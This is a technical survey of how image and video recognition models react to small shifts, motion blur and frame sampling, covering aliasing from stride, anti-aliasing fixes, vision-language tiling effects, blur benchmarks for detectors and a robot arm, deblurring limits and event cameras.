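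Azulay and Weiss use the term "shiftable", from earlier work in signal processing, for a map that meets this condition. Let r(x) be the response at position x, and let xᵢ be the positions that the stride keeps. The map is shiftable if a fixed function B can recover every response from the kept ones:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) · r(xᵢ)

The claim is that the sum over the kept positions then stays the same when the picture moves. To prove it, add up both sides over all positions x and change the order of the sums:

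Σₓ r(x) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) · Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K · Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

The inner sum Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) is the total of all the interpolation weights. Moving B to a different kept position doesn't alter its total, so this sum is the same constant K for every i. The left-hand side adds up the full map before subsampling. A shift moves those responses without changing them, so their total stays the same, and the sum over the kept positions must stay the same too. Dividing by the number of kept positions gives the average that the network uses. (The proof ignores the borders, where a real shift pushes some of the scene out of the picture and brings new pixels in.)

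The proof suggests fixing this by blurring the map before subsampling to remove detail too fine for the stride. That would be enough in a purely linear system, but a network also contains thresholds, usually ReLUs, which turn negative values into zero and can create sharp edges in a map that had none.

Azulay and Weiss show this with a row of seven values. They blur the row with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, keep every second value and apply a threshold of 5.

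| Step | First row | Sum of first row | Row shifted by one | Sum of shifted row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the blur | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 16 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 8 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 |
| Threshold, as printed in the paper | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 6, 0, 0 | 6 |
| Standard ReLU after subtracting 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 |

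The blur works, since both rows sum to 8 after subsampling. The threshold then removes every value from the first row and leaves one in the second. The paper's printed figures leave that value at 6, whereas a standard ReLU with a bias of −5 would reduce it to 1. The two rows' sums differ either way, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument.

A better blur filter would not solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss repeat the calculation with an ideal filter, which removes all the detail too fine for subsampling and nothing else. After subsampling, one row has a single peak of 1, while the shifted row has two neighbouring values of about 0.64. A threshold between 0.64 and 1 keeps the peak but deletes the entire shifted row. Whether a real network has this problem depends on the weights and thresholds it learns in training.

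### Photographers' habits

Training on random crops could in principle teach a network to compensate for stride. But a network can do well in training by giving stable answers only on the training photographs, which are far from a representative sample of possible views.

People tend to photograph an object from close up and place it in the middle. Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers and found that nearly all the pictures were centred close-ups of the face. These pictures therefore give a network few training examples of a small terrier in a corner.

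The pasted pictures fit this explanation. When the pasted picture measured about 220 pixels, close to the size the networks were designed for, a one-pixel shift changed roughly 10% of the answers. At about 100 pixels, it changed roughly 30% for the two newer Keras networks. This test alone doesn't prove the explanation, because shrinking a photograph also squeezes its detail into fewer pixels, which increases aliasing regardless of the network's training data.

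A second test avoids the difficulty by using only ordinary crops. For each photograph, Azulay and Weiss used ResNet50's features to find the ten most similar pictures in the training set. The flip rate was close to zero for photographs with very similar neighbours and approached 30% for the most unusual ones. The three networks tested had similar curves, as one would expect if they had learned the same biases from the same training set. Networks are also less confident on unusual pictures, which makes near-ties more common, but confidence predicted the flips less well than similarity did.

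### Blur, wider training and networks without stride

Zhang's fix splits max-pooling into two steps. The network first takes the maximum at every position, then blurs the result before subsampling. In his example, the full row of maxima is 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Blurring it with the weights ¼, ½, ¼ and keeping every second value gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1, while the shifted row gives 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both outputs sum to 3, whereas the outputs of ordinary max-pooling summed to 2 and 4.

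According to Azulay and Weiss, antialiasing made networks trained on the small CIFAR-10 pictures much more stable but helped far less on ImageNet. When they tested the antialiased networks, a one-pixel shift still changed about 15% of the answers for small pasted pictures, and up to 20% for the most unusual crops. They blame the remaining instability on the thresholds that follow the blur.

In *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, Lee, Yang and Wang (2020) examined features instead of labels. They placed 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white background, making 6.5 million pictures in two sizes, and compared the feature vectors from three networks. For the ordinary networks, similarity rose and fell in a regular grid as the object moved, much as expected from stride. Antialiasing removed the grid or made it much fainter, but had little effect over longer distances.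 A simple classifier using ResNet-50's features could tell whether a large object was in the left or right half of the picture with 99.2% accuracy, and antialiasing lowered this only to 99.0%.

Wider data augmentation has a limited effect. Azulay and Weiss trained one ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 images that they had shrunk and pasted onto a black background, and another on images they had enlarged and cropped. Each network became more stable mainly for the range of sizes in its own training data, and neither seemed to become insensitive to position in general.

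Removing stride altogether prevented these flips on CIFAR-10. A network without subsampling never changed its answer when a pasted picture was shifted, even at sizes absent from its training, and it was about as accurate as its ordinary counterpart, at around 80%. Both networks had the same limited training pictures, so the training set can't produce the flips by itself. The training set seems to determine where a network with stride has learned to compensate.

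The drawback is that a network which normally reduces a 224 by 224 pixel image to a 7 by 7 map would have to compute 1,024 times as many values for each feature in its last layers.

### Choosing the grid and the crop

With a stride of 2, a layer can keep either the even or the odd positions of a row, and ordinary networks always keep the same set. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) describes adaptive polyphase sampling, in which the layer compares the possible sets and keeps the one with the largest values overall. In Zhang's example, the two sets hold 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and the layer keeps the second. After a one-pixel shift, the sets swap places, and the layer still keeps 1, 1, 1, 1.

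This gives perfect invariance without blur, but only for cyclic shifts, in which the column of pixels that leaves on the right comes back on the left. When a camera turns slightly, a new column of the scene replaces the one that leaves.

Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this realistic kind of shift by moving a 224-by-224-pixel crop within a slightly larger image. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the object stayed in view. Their models included OpenCLIP, trained on two billion image-caption pairs; DINOv2, another large pretrained model; and AFC, a 2023 convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing.

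| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate, random one-pixel shift | Pictures with at least one harmful one-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 76.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| DINOv2 | 84.1% | 2.4% | 6.6% |
| AFC | 74.9% | 1.0% | 2.7% |

The figure for ResNet50 is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for its PyTorch version. OpenCLIP was no steadier despite its very large training set, so more data alone doesn't remove the problem. DINOv2 did better, but so did ConvNeXt-L, which was trained only on ImageNet.

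Shifman and Weiss give a much more alarming figure in their summary, where they say a one-pixel shift can significantly change how the best models represent about 40% of pictures. That figure comes from a stricter test, in which they used the model's feature vector to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class and counted a failure if any one-pixel shift led to a different picture. Among 1,300 photographs of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar, so a different match need not be a recognition error. The table is the better guide for someone who only needs the label.

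One repair changes the network's input and leaves the network itself unchanged. A program scores every 140-by-140-pixel crop of the image and passes only the highest-scoring crop to the network. If the same crop scores highest before and after a shift, the network receives identical pixels and must give the same answer. The score needn't relate to the object. A fixed random formula works, as long as it depends only on the pixels in the crop.

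For a picture n pixels wide, a crop k pixels wide and shifts of up to Δ pixels, the chance that every shift leaves the same crop on top is at least

((n − k + 1 − 2Δ) / (n − k + 1 + 2Δ))²

With n = 224, k = 140 and Δ = 1, this is (83/87)², or about 91%. The guarantee falls quickly for larger shifts, to 42% for nine pixels. In practice the network often gives the same label even when a different crop is selected. With the random formula, DINOv2's flip rate for one-pixel shifts fell from 2.4% to 0.5%, and its accuracy from 84.1% to 82.7%. Other models lost more accuracy. ConvNeXt-L lost about five points, presumably because it handles the smaller crop less well.

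### Vision transformers

A Vision Transformer starts by cutting the picture into squares. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, point out that this step is mathematically a convolution whose stride equals the width of a square. With 16-pixel squares, the model takes one step of 16 pixels, where a convolutional network takes several smaller steps across its layers. A one-pixel shift changes the contents of every square. Shifman and Weiss saw the probability of the correct label oscillate as they moved a picture across DINOv2's squares.

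Michaeli and Soudry modified XCiT, a transformer that begins with a few convolutional layers. They filtered out fine detail before each subsampling step. To address the threshold problem, they computed each nonlinear function on a finer grid, filtered the result and then returned to the coarse grid. They did not need to change XCiT's attention, which multiplies pairs of features and sums the products over the whole image. A shift moves both features together, so the sum stays the same.

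They compared this version with the original and with one that used polyphase sampling:

| Version of XCiT-Small | Accuracy | Flip rate, whole-pixel shifts | Flip rate, half-pixel shifts | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0% | 8.6% | 10.2% | 69 hours |
| Polyphase sampling | 81.3% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 98 hours |
| Alias-free | 81.8% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 487 hours |

These shifts are random, cyclic and of varying size, so the rates aren't directly comparable with those for one-pixel shifts. Polyphase sampling fails on half-pixel shifts because it chooses among whole-pixel grids, none of which can undo a half-pixel shift. This matters in practice because camera movement rarely shifts an image by a whole number of pixels. The alias-free version handled both whole-pixel and half-pixel shifts, and also did best under realistic shifts. It took seven times as long to train, which may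 be why such designs remain rare.

### Vision-language models

Many recent vision-language models also divide a picture into tiles according to its size, so one extra pixel of height can change the division. In an example from *Reading Right, Answering Wrong* (Lin, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a one-pixel difference in height switched MiniCPM-V-4.5 from four tiles to two, and its answer about the number below the name "LOPEZ" changed from "24" to "1".

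Lin and colleagues tested how much the switch itself matters. For each picture they made one pair of versions that differed by one pixel and fell on opposite sides of such a threshold, and another pair that also differed by one pixel but had the same division. Across seven models and four sets of questions, answers changed between right and wrong more often in the first kind of pair, by 5.59 percentage points on average. The excess was largest for questions about scanned documents, at 7.32 points. (InternVL3-8B had the highest average of any model, but some of its results come from only 22 pictures.)

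They then kept the picture identical and changed only the division. In the four models they examined this way, this switched more answers between right and wrong than altering the picture by one pixel with the division held fixed. So aliasing can't be the whole explanation for these models. Using the same division for both versions reduced disagreement by 3 to 9 points. The finer division also made three of the four models slightly more accurate, though one of them then processed 44% more visual tokens.

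The information often survives a change in how the image is divided. In 59.3% of 300 errors caused by such a change, the model could read out the correct answer when told what to read. Lin and colleagues eventually recovered 97.2% of the cases where it could, but that figure combines many kinds of help, some of which used the reference answers. Asking the model to check its answer recovered 18.5% of these cases.

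Commercial models are also sensitive to shifts. Rosenfeld and colleagues moved pictures sideways by 4 to 16 pixels, with pixels pushed off one edge reappearing at the other. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o changed 8% of its answers, and 19% of the pictures had at least one shift that changed the answer. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 7% and 17%. Both models have since been replaced, and these tests used only 560 pictures. In the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, questions that required counting were especially fragile. At least one shift changed the answer to 31% of them, compared with 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

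Larger spatial changes also reduce accuracy more than their appearance suggests. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) applied 49 kinds of distortion to pictures with multiple-choice questions. A mild "glass blur", which scrambles pixels locally, lowered accuracy on one test by an average of 8.1 points across nine models, while a severe darkening lowered it by 1.6. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling and geometric distortion. These distortions were much stronger than a one-pixel shift, and people might also struggle with some of the pictures.

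It is less clear that photographers' habits explain how these models behave. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (2025) reports higher accuracy for objects near the edges of the picture than at the centre, the opposite of what those habits would predict. The way a model divides the picture, or the mixture of documents and screenshots in its training data, might matter more, but this result doesn't distinguish between these two explanations.

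### Neighbouring frames of a video

Nearby video frames differ in small ways that no experimenter designed. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) picked one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four trained reviewers removed every neighbouring frame that looked noticeably different or had the wrong label. A network got credit for a video only if it labelled every remaining frame correctly.

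A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labelled 67.5% of the chosen frames correctly in the first of two collections, but only 52.5% of the videos passed the worst-frame test. In the second collection, the figures were 57.0% and 43.8%. The network failed on a nearly identical frame a moment earlier or later in roughly one in five of the videos whose chosen frame it recognised in both collections.

These losses look larger than those from a one-pixel shift partly because the test takes the worst of about 20 frames. An earlier study that did not use the worst frame found a loss of only about 3% for the best classifiers. Neighbouring frames also differ in more than position, since an animal may turn its head or the light may change. Aliasing could still contribute, because Azulay and Weiss's proof extends to pictures whose parts move separately. In one of their examples, a barely visible change in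 an otter's posture made the network's score collapse. But we can't tell from the video results how much of the loss comes from aliasing.

Further training on video frames raised accuracy but did not reliably reduce the drop from the chosen frames to the worst ones. On the first collection, accuracy on the chosen frames rose to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at 15.1 points. On the second, the drop shrank from 13.2 to 9.4 points. Shankar and colleagues also suspected damage from video compression, so they tested networks trained on noisy, blurred or compressed pictures, but those networks lost just as much accuracy.

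Visibly different frames explain little of the drop. The reviewers rejected about 19% of the pairs, including those in which the amount of blur changed noticeably. For a ResNet-152 further trained on video, removing the rejected frames reduced the drop by 1.8 points in one collection and 1.1 in the other.

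## Motion blur in single images

A camera needs time to collect light. Anything that moves across the picture during that time spreads its light over several pixels, and each of those pixels records an average of whatever passed over it. No one removes the blurred pictures before they reach a recogniser in a car or on a phone.

### An average along a path

The length of the smear follows from the geometry of the camera. An object at distance d, standing a distance X to one side of the camera's axis, appears f·X/d pixels from the centre of the picture, where f is the focal length measured in pixels. If the object moves sideways at speed v during an exposure of length t, X changes by v·t, which gives

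blur length = f · v · t / d

Suppose a car crosses the view 10 metres away at 15 metres per second, and the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels. An exposure of 1/100 of a second smears each point on the car across 1,000 × 15 × 0.01 / 10 = 15 pixels, while an exposure of 1/1000 of a second reduces the smear to 1.5 pixels.

The formula covers only sideways movement. The image of a car driving straight at the camera grows during the exposure, so it smears outwards. Turning the camera smears everything by about f times the angle in radians, whatever the distance. If an unsteady hand turns the same camera by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) per second, the blur is 1 pixel for an exposure of 1/100 of a second but 10 pixels for 1/10 of a second, which a dim room may require.

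Only the blur that remains in the recogniser's input affects the result. Shrinking a photograph from 2,000 pixels wide to 224 reduces a 15-pixel smear to 1.7 pixels, while cropping around a car at full resolution keeps all 15. A classifier given the whole shrunken photograph can therefore label the scene easily, even if a program given the crop can't read the car's number plate.

### Which detail disappears

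The blur kernel is the set of weights with which neighbouring pixels contribute to a blurred one. Steady movement over n pixels gives n equal weights. If s(x) is the sharp picture's brightness at position x, then

blurred(x) = (s(x) + s(x − 1) + … + s(x − n + 1)) / n

If a fence's railings repeat every 15 pixels, a 15-pixel blur along the fence turns it flat grey. Each blurred pixel averages 15 pixels of the original, which cover one railing and one gap wherever the average starts, so every blurred pixel is the same.

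For smooth light and dark bands that repeat every p pixels, the blur multiplies the contrast by

R(p) = sin(πn/p) / (n · sin(π/p))

A negative value means that light and dark bands have changed places. With n = 15, the formula gives:

| Bands repeat every | Contrast left |
|---|---|
| 100 pixels | 96% |
| 60 pixels | 90% |
| 30 pixels | 64% |
| 20 pixels | 30% |
| 15 pixels | 0% |
| 14 pixels | 7%, reversed |
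| 10 pixels | 22%, reversed |
| 7.5 pixels | 0% |

Such a blur preserves the outline of a large car but removes most of its grille pattern. At an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, the blur is 1.5 pixels, and bands that repeat every 15 pixels keep 98% of their contrast.

Motion blur also removes detail mainly along the direction of movement. Sideways movement smears vertical edges and leaves horizontal ones sharp, so filters in a network's early layers that respond to vertical edges receive a much weaker signal than the others. In *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, Sayed and Brostow (2020) suspected that this imbalance causes errors because networks normally process textures that vary in size but not in proportions. One remedy they tried was to squeeze the image along the direction of the blur before the network processes it.

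### Moving cameras, moving objects and artificial blur

Camera shake blurs nearly the whole picture, while an object's own motion blurs only that object and mixes it with the background in the pixels along its edges. If the object covers a pixel for a fraction α of the exposure, the pixel records α × object + (1 − α) × background. If a photographer follows a runner with the camera, the runner stays fairly sharp and the background is smeared.

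Most experimenters compute the blur instead of photographing it, because this gives them a sharp and a blurred version of the same picture with the same correct label. The simplest method uses a straight-line kernel. Sayed and Brostow simulated a hand-held camera more closely. Their program moves an imaginary camera by random accelerations, pulls it back towards its starting point and sometimes adds a jerk. It then cuts the path short to imitate a shorter exposure. Both methods apply the blur to the whole picture, so they don't reproduce a moving object in a still scene.

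Averaging successive frames of a high-speed video simulates the blur of moving objects. GoPro, a standard dataset of 3,214 pairs of blurred and sharp images, was made this way from video shot at 240 frames per second. But if an object moves five pixels between frames, the average shows a row of faint copies instead of the continuous smear a real exposure would produce.

GoPro's "sharp" pictures often contain some blur too, according to *Subtle Motion Blur Detection and Segmentation from Static Image Artworks* (Samarth, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a paper on detecting faint blur in film frames that a streaming service might use as cover images. The paper also cites work by Rim and colleagues, who used a beam splitter to photograph real blur together with a sharp reference. Deblurring networks trained on GoPro failed on those photographs, so results with artificial blur need checking on real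 photographs before anyone relies on them.

### Classifiers in 2019

The best-known early measurements come from ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich made by applying 15 kinds of artificial corruption, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation photographs. One kind was motion blur, always along a straight line. The networks they tested had been trained only on clean photographs.

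For each corruption, the score is a network's error rates summed over the five strengths and divided by the same sum for AlexNet, expressed as a percentage. ResNet-50 scored 78 on motion blur, meaning that it made 78% as many errors as AlexNet. On clean pictures, the two networks' error rates were 23.9% and 43.5%, so ResNet-50 made only 55% as many errors. Motion blur therefore removed about half of ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet.

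We can't tell from these scores whether blur is worse than other corruptions such as noise. ResNet-50 scored 82 on one kind of noise, but that is relative to AlexNet's errors on noise, and AlexNet may have made more or fewer errors on noise than on blur.

Hendrycks and Dietterich assume that people cope well with blur. They cite an experiment by Dodge and Karam in which people recognised blurred pictures better than convolutional networks did, even after the networks had been trained on blurred images. The experiment used Gaussian blur, which is the same in every direction, so it is only indirect evidence about motion blur.

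### Object detectors and the question of severity

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. Open-vocabulary detectors look for whatever the user describes in words. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 versions of six such detectors on 5,000 photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes. They scored each detector by mean average precision, a measure from 0 to 100 of how accurately it names objects and places boxes.

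The table shows each detector's score on the original photographs and the share of that score it kept under three types of distortion. Pixelation shrinks the picture and enlarges it again, and turbulence imitates the shimmer of hot air.

| Detector | Image encoder | Original score | Kept, motion blur | Kept, pixelation | Kept, turbulence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIP-T | Swin-T | 46.6 | 63% | 56% | 39% |
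| GLIP-L | Swin-L | 51.2 | 70% | 67% | 51% |
| MM-Grounding-DINO-L | Swin-L | 53.0 | 73% | 71% | 54% |
| GLEE-Lite | ResNet-50 | 53.7 | 58% | 50% | 27% |
| GLEE-Pro | EVA-02-L | 61.7 | 73% | 84% | 51% |
| YOLO-World-L | YOLOv8-L | 45.4 | 60% | 22% | 32% |

Every detector Pathak and colleagues tested kept more of its score under motion blur than under turbulence. The choice of severity probably explains most of this difference, so the result doesn't show that motion blur is a mild problem. They used only one strength of each disturbance. They picked motion blur as an example of a disturbance that leaves a network's internal features close to those of clean pictures, and turbulence as an example of one that separates them. They also note that a disturbance can move from the first group to the second as it gets stronger, so a longer blur might well have lowered scores as much as their turbulence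 did.

All three disturbances were applied to the same photographs, so the choice of photographs can't explain the difference between them, but it does affect how large the losses are. The detectors kept more of their scores on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller collections with large, isolated objects. Only about 10% of its objects measure 32 by 32 pixels or less, compared with 42% in COCO. Object size may matter because the blur kernel's 15-pixel smear is half the width of a 30-pixel bicycle but only a twentieth of the width of a 300-pixel bus.

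The relative severity of some disturbances depends on the model. GLEE-Pro performed better under pixelation than under motion blur, while YOLO-World-L performed far worse under pixelation. The image encoder seems to matter most. GLEE-Lite and GLEE-Pro went through the same stages of training, but GLEE-Pro, which has the larger encoder, kept 73% of its score under blur, while GLEE-Lite kept 58%. The benefit of size levels off, since the B and L versions of MM-Grounding-DINO both kept 73%. The number of training images was only weakly to moderately linked to robustness.

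A fair ranking of the disturbances would require matching their strengths, for instance by setting each to a level at which people make the same number of mistakes. Without that, the table compares detectors more reliably than it compares disturbances.

Some of the loss may also come from the scoring. A 15-pixel smear turns an object 30 pixels wide into a streak about 45 pixels wide. If the detector draws its box around the whole streak and the correct box keeps the object's original width, the two share 30 of 45 pixels, an overlap of 67%. This box counts as correct under COCO's lenient threshold of 50% but not under a threshold of 75%, and COCO's main score averages over thresholds from 50% to 95%. Sayed and Brostow identified this mismatch in earlier tests of blurred pictures. The mismatch matters little for an object 300 pixels wide, where the overlap would be 95%.

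### Detectors of AI-generated images

Some classifiers only distinguish photographs from pictures made by image generators. Many rely on traces that generators leave in the finest detail when they build a picture from a smaller grid of values. Blur removes fine detail first, so it should hurt these classifiers more than classifiers that name objects.

*DINO-Detect* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on pictures from Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, with and without added blur. The detectors below were trained on other pictures. The figures are averages over the three sites, each weighted equally.

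| Detector | Accuracy, original pictures | Accuracy, blurred pictures |
|---|---|---|
| NPR | 82.0% | 55.9% |
| CLIP | 79.1% | 50.0% |
| UnivFD | 73.6% | 52.9% |
| Effort, trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 81.9% | 70.0% |
| DINO-Detect | 95.6% | 88.4% |

Guessing gives 50% on an evenly divided set, so blur left three of the five detectors almost unable to tell the two kinds of picture apart. This failure differs from misnaming a blurred dog, which a person can often still see, because people can't see the traces that a detector such as NPR relies on. DINO-Detect scored 88.4%, so the blurred pictures still contained usable evidence, and lost information doesn't fully explain the other detectors' failures.

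Shen and colleagues attribute the failures partly to attention, meaning the parts of the picture a network draws most of its information from. Even mild blur shifted several detectors' attention from the main subject to the background. But this explanation doesn't fit all of their results. UnivFD's accuracy fell close to chance even though its attention stayed comparatively stable, and Effort did better than the other older detectors despite large changes in its attention.

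A second test used 3,500 generated pictures and as many real photographs, all blurred. DINO-Detect got 81.0% right, Effort 70.8% and NPR 44.3%. The generated pictures came from prompts that asked for blur, so they imitate the look of a smear and weren't made by averaging movement. There are no sharp versions for comparison, so the test can rank detectors but can't measure how much accuracy they lose to blur.

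### A robot arm with long exposures

Blurred pictures can make a robot move incorrectly. *E-VLA* (Zhai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model. It takes pictures and a written instruction and returns movements for a robot arm. The camera was on the arm's wrist, so it moved with the arm. The model had learned from demonstrations recorded without motion blur.

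One task was to pick up an object and drop it into a cup. The success rate was 100% with an exposure of 100 milliseconds, 85% at 200, 40% at 300, 30% at 400, 15% at 500 and 0% at 1,000. In a second task, sorting objects by colour, the success rate fell from 77.5% at 100 milliseconds to 52.5% at 300 and 5% at 1,000.

The blur formula gives a rough idea of the smears. A camera with a picture 346 pixels wide and a field of view of just over 100 degrees has a focal length of about 140 pixels. If the wrist moves at 10 centimetres per second, 20 centimetres from the object, the smear is 7 pixels long at 100 milliseconds, 21 at 300 and 70 at 1,000. The last is a fifth of the picture's width. (The speed and the distance are assumptions for the sake of the estimate.)

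The experiment is valuable because the blur came from a real camera, but it can't isolate the effect of blur. Zhai and colleagues adjusted the lighting together with the exposure. A long exposure also makes the robot react late, because the model plans the next 1.3 seconds of movement from a picture that averages the scene over up to the previous second. The test used only ten object positions, with partial credit for an object picked up but not placed. The fall from 100% to 0% is far too large to be chance, but a difference of 10 points between two exposures could come from a single attempt.

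### Training on blurred pictures

The most obvious fix is to add blurred images to the training data. An early study by Vasiljevic and colleagues, summarised by Hendrycks and Dietterich, found that training a classifier on one kind of blur did not prepare it for others, and that training on several kinds at once could slightly reduce performance. Sayed and Brostow got a better result for object detection by training separate networks for different kinds of camera movement, with a small estimator that selects the network for each image.

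Of the five groups of repairs that Sayed and Brostow compared, correcting the training labels improved detection most. If a simulated motion path starts at the object's original position and runs to the right, the smeared object is no longer in the middle of its box, and the network learns to put boxes in the wrong place. Sayed and Brostow centred each kernel, so that the box marks the object's average position during the exposure, and enlarged the boxes to cover the whole smear. The other groups included general-purpose augmentation and adjusting the network's internal averages to each new picture.

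DINO-Detect uses blurred copies differently. It first trains a "teacher" on sharp pictures, then trains a "student" to give the same outputs for blurred copies as the teacher gives for the sharp originals. Both use the same very large pretrained image encoder, DINOv3, whose weights stay fixed. The benefit partly carried over to other kinds of blur, with accuracies between 76% and 83% on four of them. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the blurred copies. DINO-Detect was already at least ten points ahead of the other detectors on the original pictures, so much of its accuracy probably comes from the encoder.

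Evidence from specialised uses is thinner. In *Motion Blur Robust Wheat Pest Damage Detection with Dynamic Fuzzy Feature Fusion*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a modified detector on blurred pictures of wheat. They report that it beat the ordinary version by about 10.4% in one part of the paper and 12.7% in another. The roughly 3,500 original pictures are private, so other researchers can't check which figure is right.

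Training can teach a recogniser to rely on detail that survives the blur, such as outlines, but it can't restore detail that the exposure averaged away. Blur can also interfere with defences against adversarial patches (discussed later).

### Why deblurring can't always restore the detail

Another approach is to sharpen the picture first, without changing the recogniser. If the kernel is known, a program can in principle undo the blur by dividing the contrast of each pattern by R(p). With a 15-pixel blur, bands that repeat every 30 pixels keep 64% of their contrast, so multiplying that contrast by about 1.6 restores it.

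For bands that repeat every 14 pixels, R is −1/15, so dividing by R amplifies the noise in the picture 15 times. For bands that repeat every 15 pixels, R is zero, and the program can't divide by it. A fence with railings every 15 pixels and a plain grey wall give exactly the same blurred picture, so no calculation on that picture alone can determine which one was there.

When blur has destroyed detail, a deblurring network fills it in with whatever usually appears in such places in its training pictures, which is a prior in the sense used earlier for speech. The result can look convincing but be wrong. For example, the network may draw clear digits on a number plate that differ from the real ones.

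Real blur sometimes removes less detail than the blur in this example. A camera that shakes unevenly gives a kernel with unequal weights, which may weaken a pattern without removing it. A second picture with a different blur can also supply the missing pattern, since a 10-pixel blur leaves 42% of the contrast in bands that repeat every 15 pixels. Some methods that Sayed and Brostow list combine a burst of differently blurred pictures. Others use a coded shutter, which opens and closes in an irregular pattern during the exposure so that no pattern in the image averages out completely.

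When Sayed and Brostow deblurred pictures before passing them to an object detector, the detector improved only partly, and the whole process took 12 times as long. One likely reason is that deblurred pictures differ from sharp photographs in ways not represented in the detector's training data. Deblurring has since improved. Samarth and colleagues report that the best results on GoPro rose from 29.1 decibels for the first network to 33.7 for a later one, cutting the mean squared error to about a third. But these figures measure closeness to GoPro's sharp pictures, not recognition accuracy, and GoPro's artificial blur transferred badly to real photographs.

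Restoration also adds delay. Zhang and colleagues report that some earlier restoration methods take about 300 milliseconds, during which a car moving at 15 metres per second travels 4.5 metres.

### Shorter exposures and event cameras

Shortening the exposure prevents the blur instead of repairing it, but it also reduces the light. Photons arrive at random, and when a pixel collects N of them on average, the count typically varies by √N. If a pixel collects 1,000 photons in 1/100 of a second, the variation is about 3%. In 1/1000 of a second it collects 100, and the variation rises to 10%. (In video, a shorter exposure also leaves longer gaps between frames, in which a fast movement can go unrecorded.)

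Zhai and colleagues found that with the exposure fixed at 10 milliseconds, success at the cup task fell from 100% at 75 lux to 70% at 35, 35% at 30 and 0% at 25. (A lit office has several hundred lux.) Software that brightened the images raised the success rate at 30 lux to as much as 80%, but at 20 lux no such method got above 10%. A larger robot model, π0.5, also failed completely at 20 lux when given only images. In dim light, an engineer therefore has to choose between short exposures, which give noisy images, and long ones, which blur motion, and either can make the robot fail.

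An event camera partly avoids the choice. Each pixel independently sends a signal only when its brightness changes, giving the time to within microseconds and whether the pixel became brighter or darker. There is no shared exposure to average over. Zhai and colleagues used a camera that records both ordinary pictures and events. They gave the events to the robot model either as coloured dots drawn on the picture or through an adapter, a small added network that feeds them into the image encoder.

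| Exposure | Pictures only | Events painted on | Event adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 ms | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| 300 ms | 40% | 90% | 85% |
| 400 ms | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| 500 ms | 15% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 ms | 0% | 20% | 25% |

These are success rates at the cup task. The events helped most in the middle of the range. With one-second exposures, the robot still failed at least three times out of four. None of these models had trained on blurred pictures, so the gain must come from the events. The experiment doesn't show whether ordinary blur training would have achieved as much for less money. The team trained another model on darkened and blurred pictures, but tested it only in low light, where its average success rose from 47.9% to 51.7%.

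A robot model needs something like a picture, so a program has to collect the events from an event camera over some period. If the period is too short, a slow movement leaves too few events to show an object, and if it is too long, a fast movement still blurs. Collecting the latest 2,000 events, however long they took to arrive, worked better than any fixed period. In the low-light tests, its average success rate was 94.2%, compared with 82.5% for the best fixed period, 20 milliseconds.

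Colour is harder to recover because events record only changes in brightness. Once the gripper holds an object, the object moves with the wrist camera and its image hardly changes, so it produces almost no events. In the sorting task, the arm still grasped objects reliably when the ordinary pictures were poor, but it often put them in the wrong-coloured cup.

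## Fast movement in video

A model can miss an event even when every frame of the video is sharp, because few models use every frame. Software first selects some of the frames. An encoder turns them into vectors, a further step compresses the vectors into a limited number of tokens, and the language model receives these tokens along with the question. A quick event can fall between the selected frames or be lost in the compression. Information about the event can also reach the language model intact but have no effect on the answer.

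### Selecting the frames

Some models sample one or two frames a second, while others sample a fixed number of frames spaced evenly over the video. *MotionBench* (Hong, Cheng et al., 2025) notes that several leading models of the time accepted only 16 to 64 frames. In a five-minute video, even 64 frames are almost five seconds apart.

At one frame a second, a goalkeeper's 0.4-second touch of the ball has a 40% chance of appearing in a frame. In general, an action that lasts d seconds appears in d × r frames on average at r frames a second. At 16 frames a second, the average is 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, and the touch always appears in six or seven frames.

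One frame is often too few, since a picture of a hand in mid-air doesn't reveal whether the hand is rising or falling. The chance of getting two frames grows much more slowly:

| Frames per second | Touch appears in at least one frame | Touch appears in at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (64 frames in five minutes) | 9% | 0% |
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |
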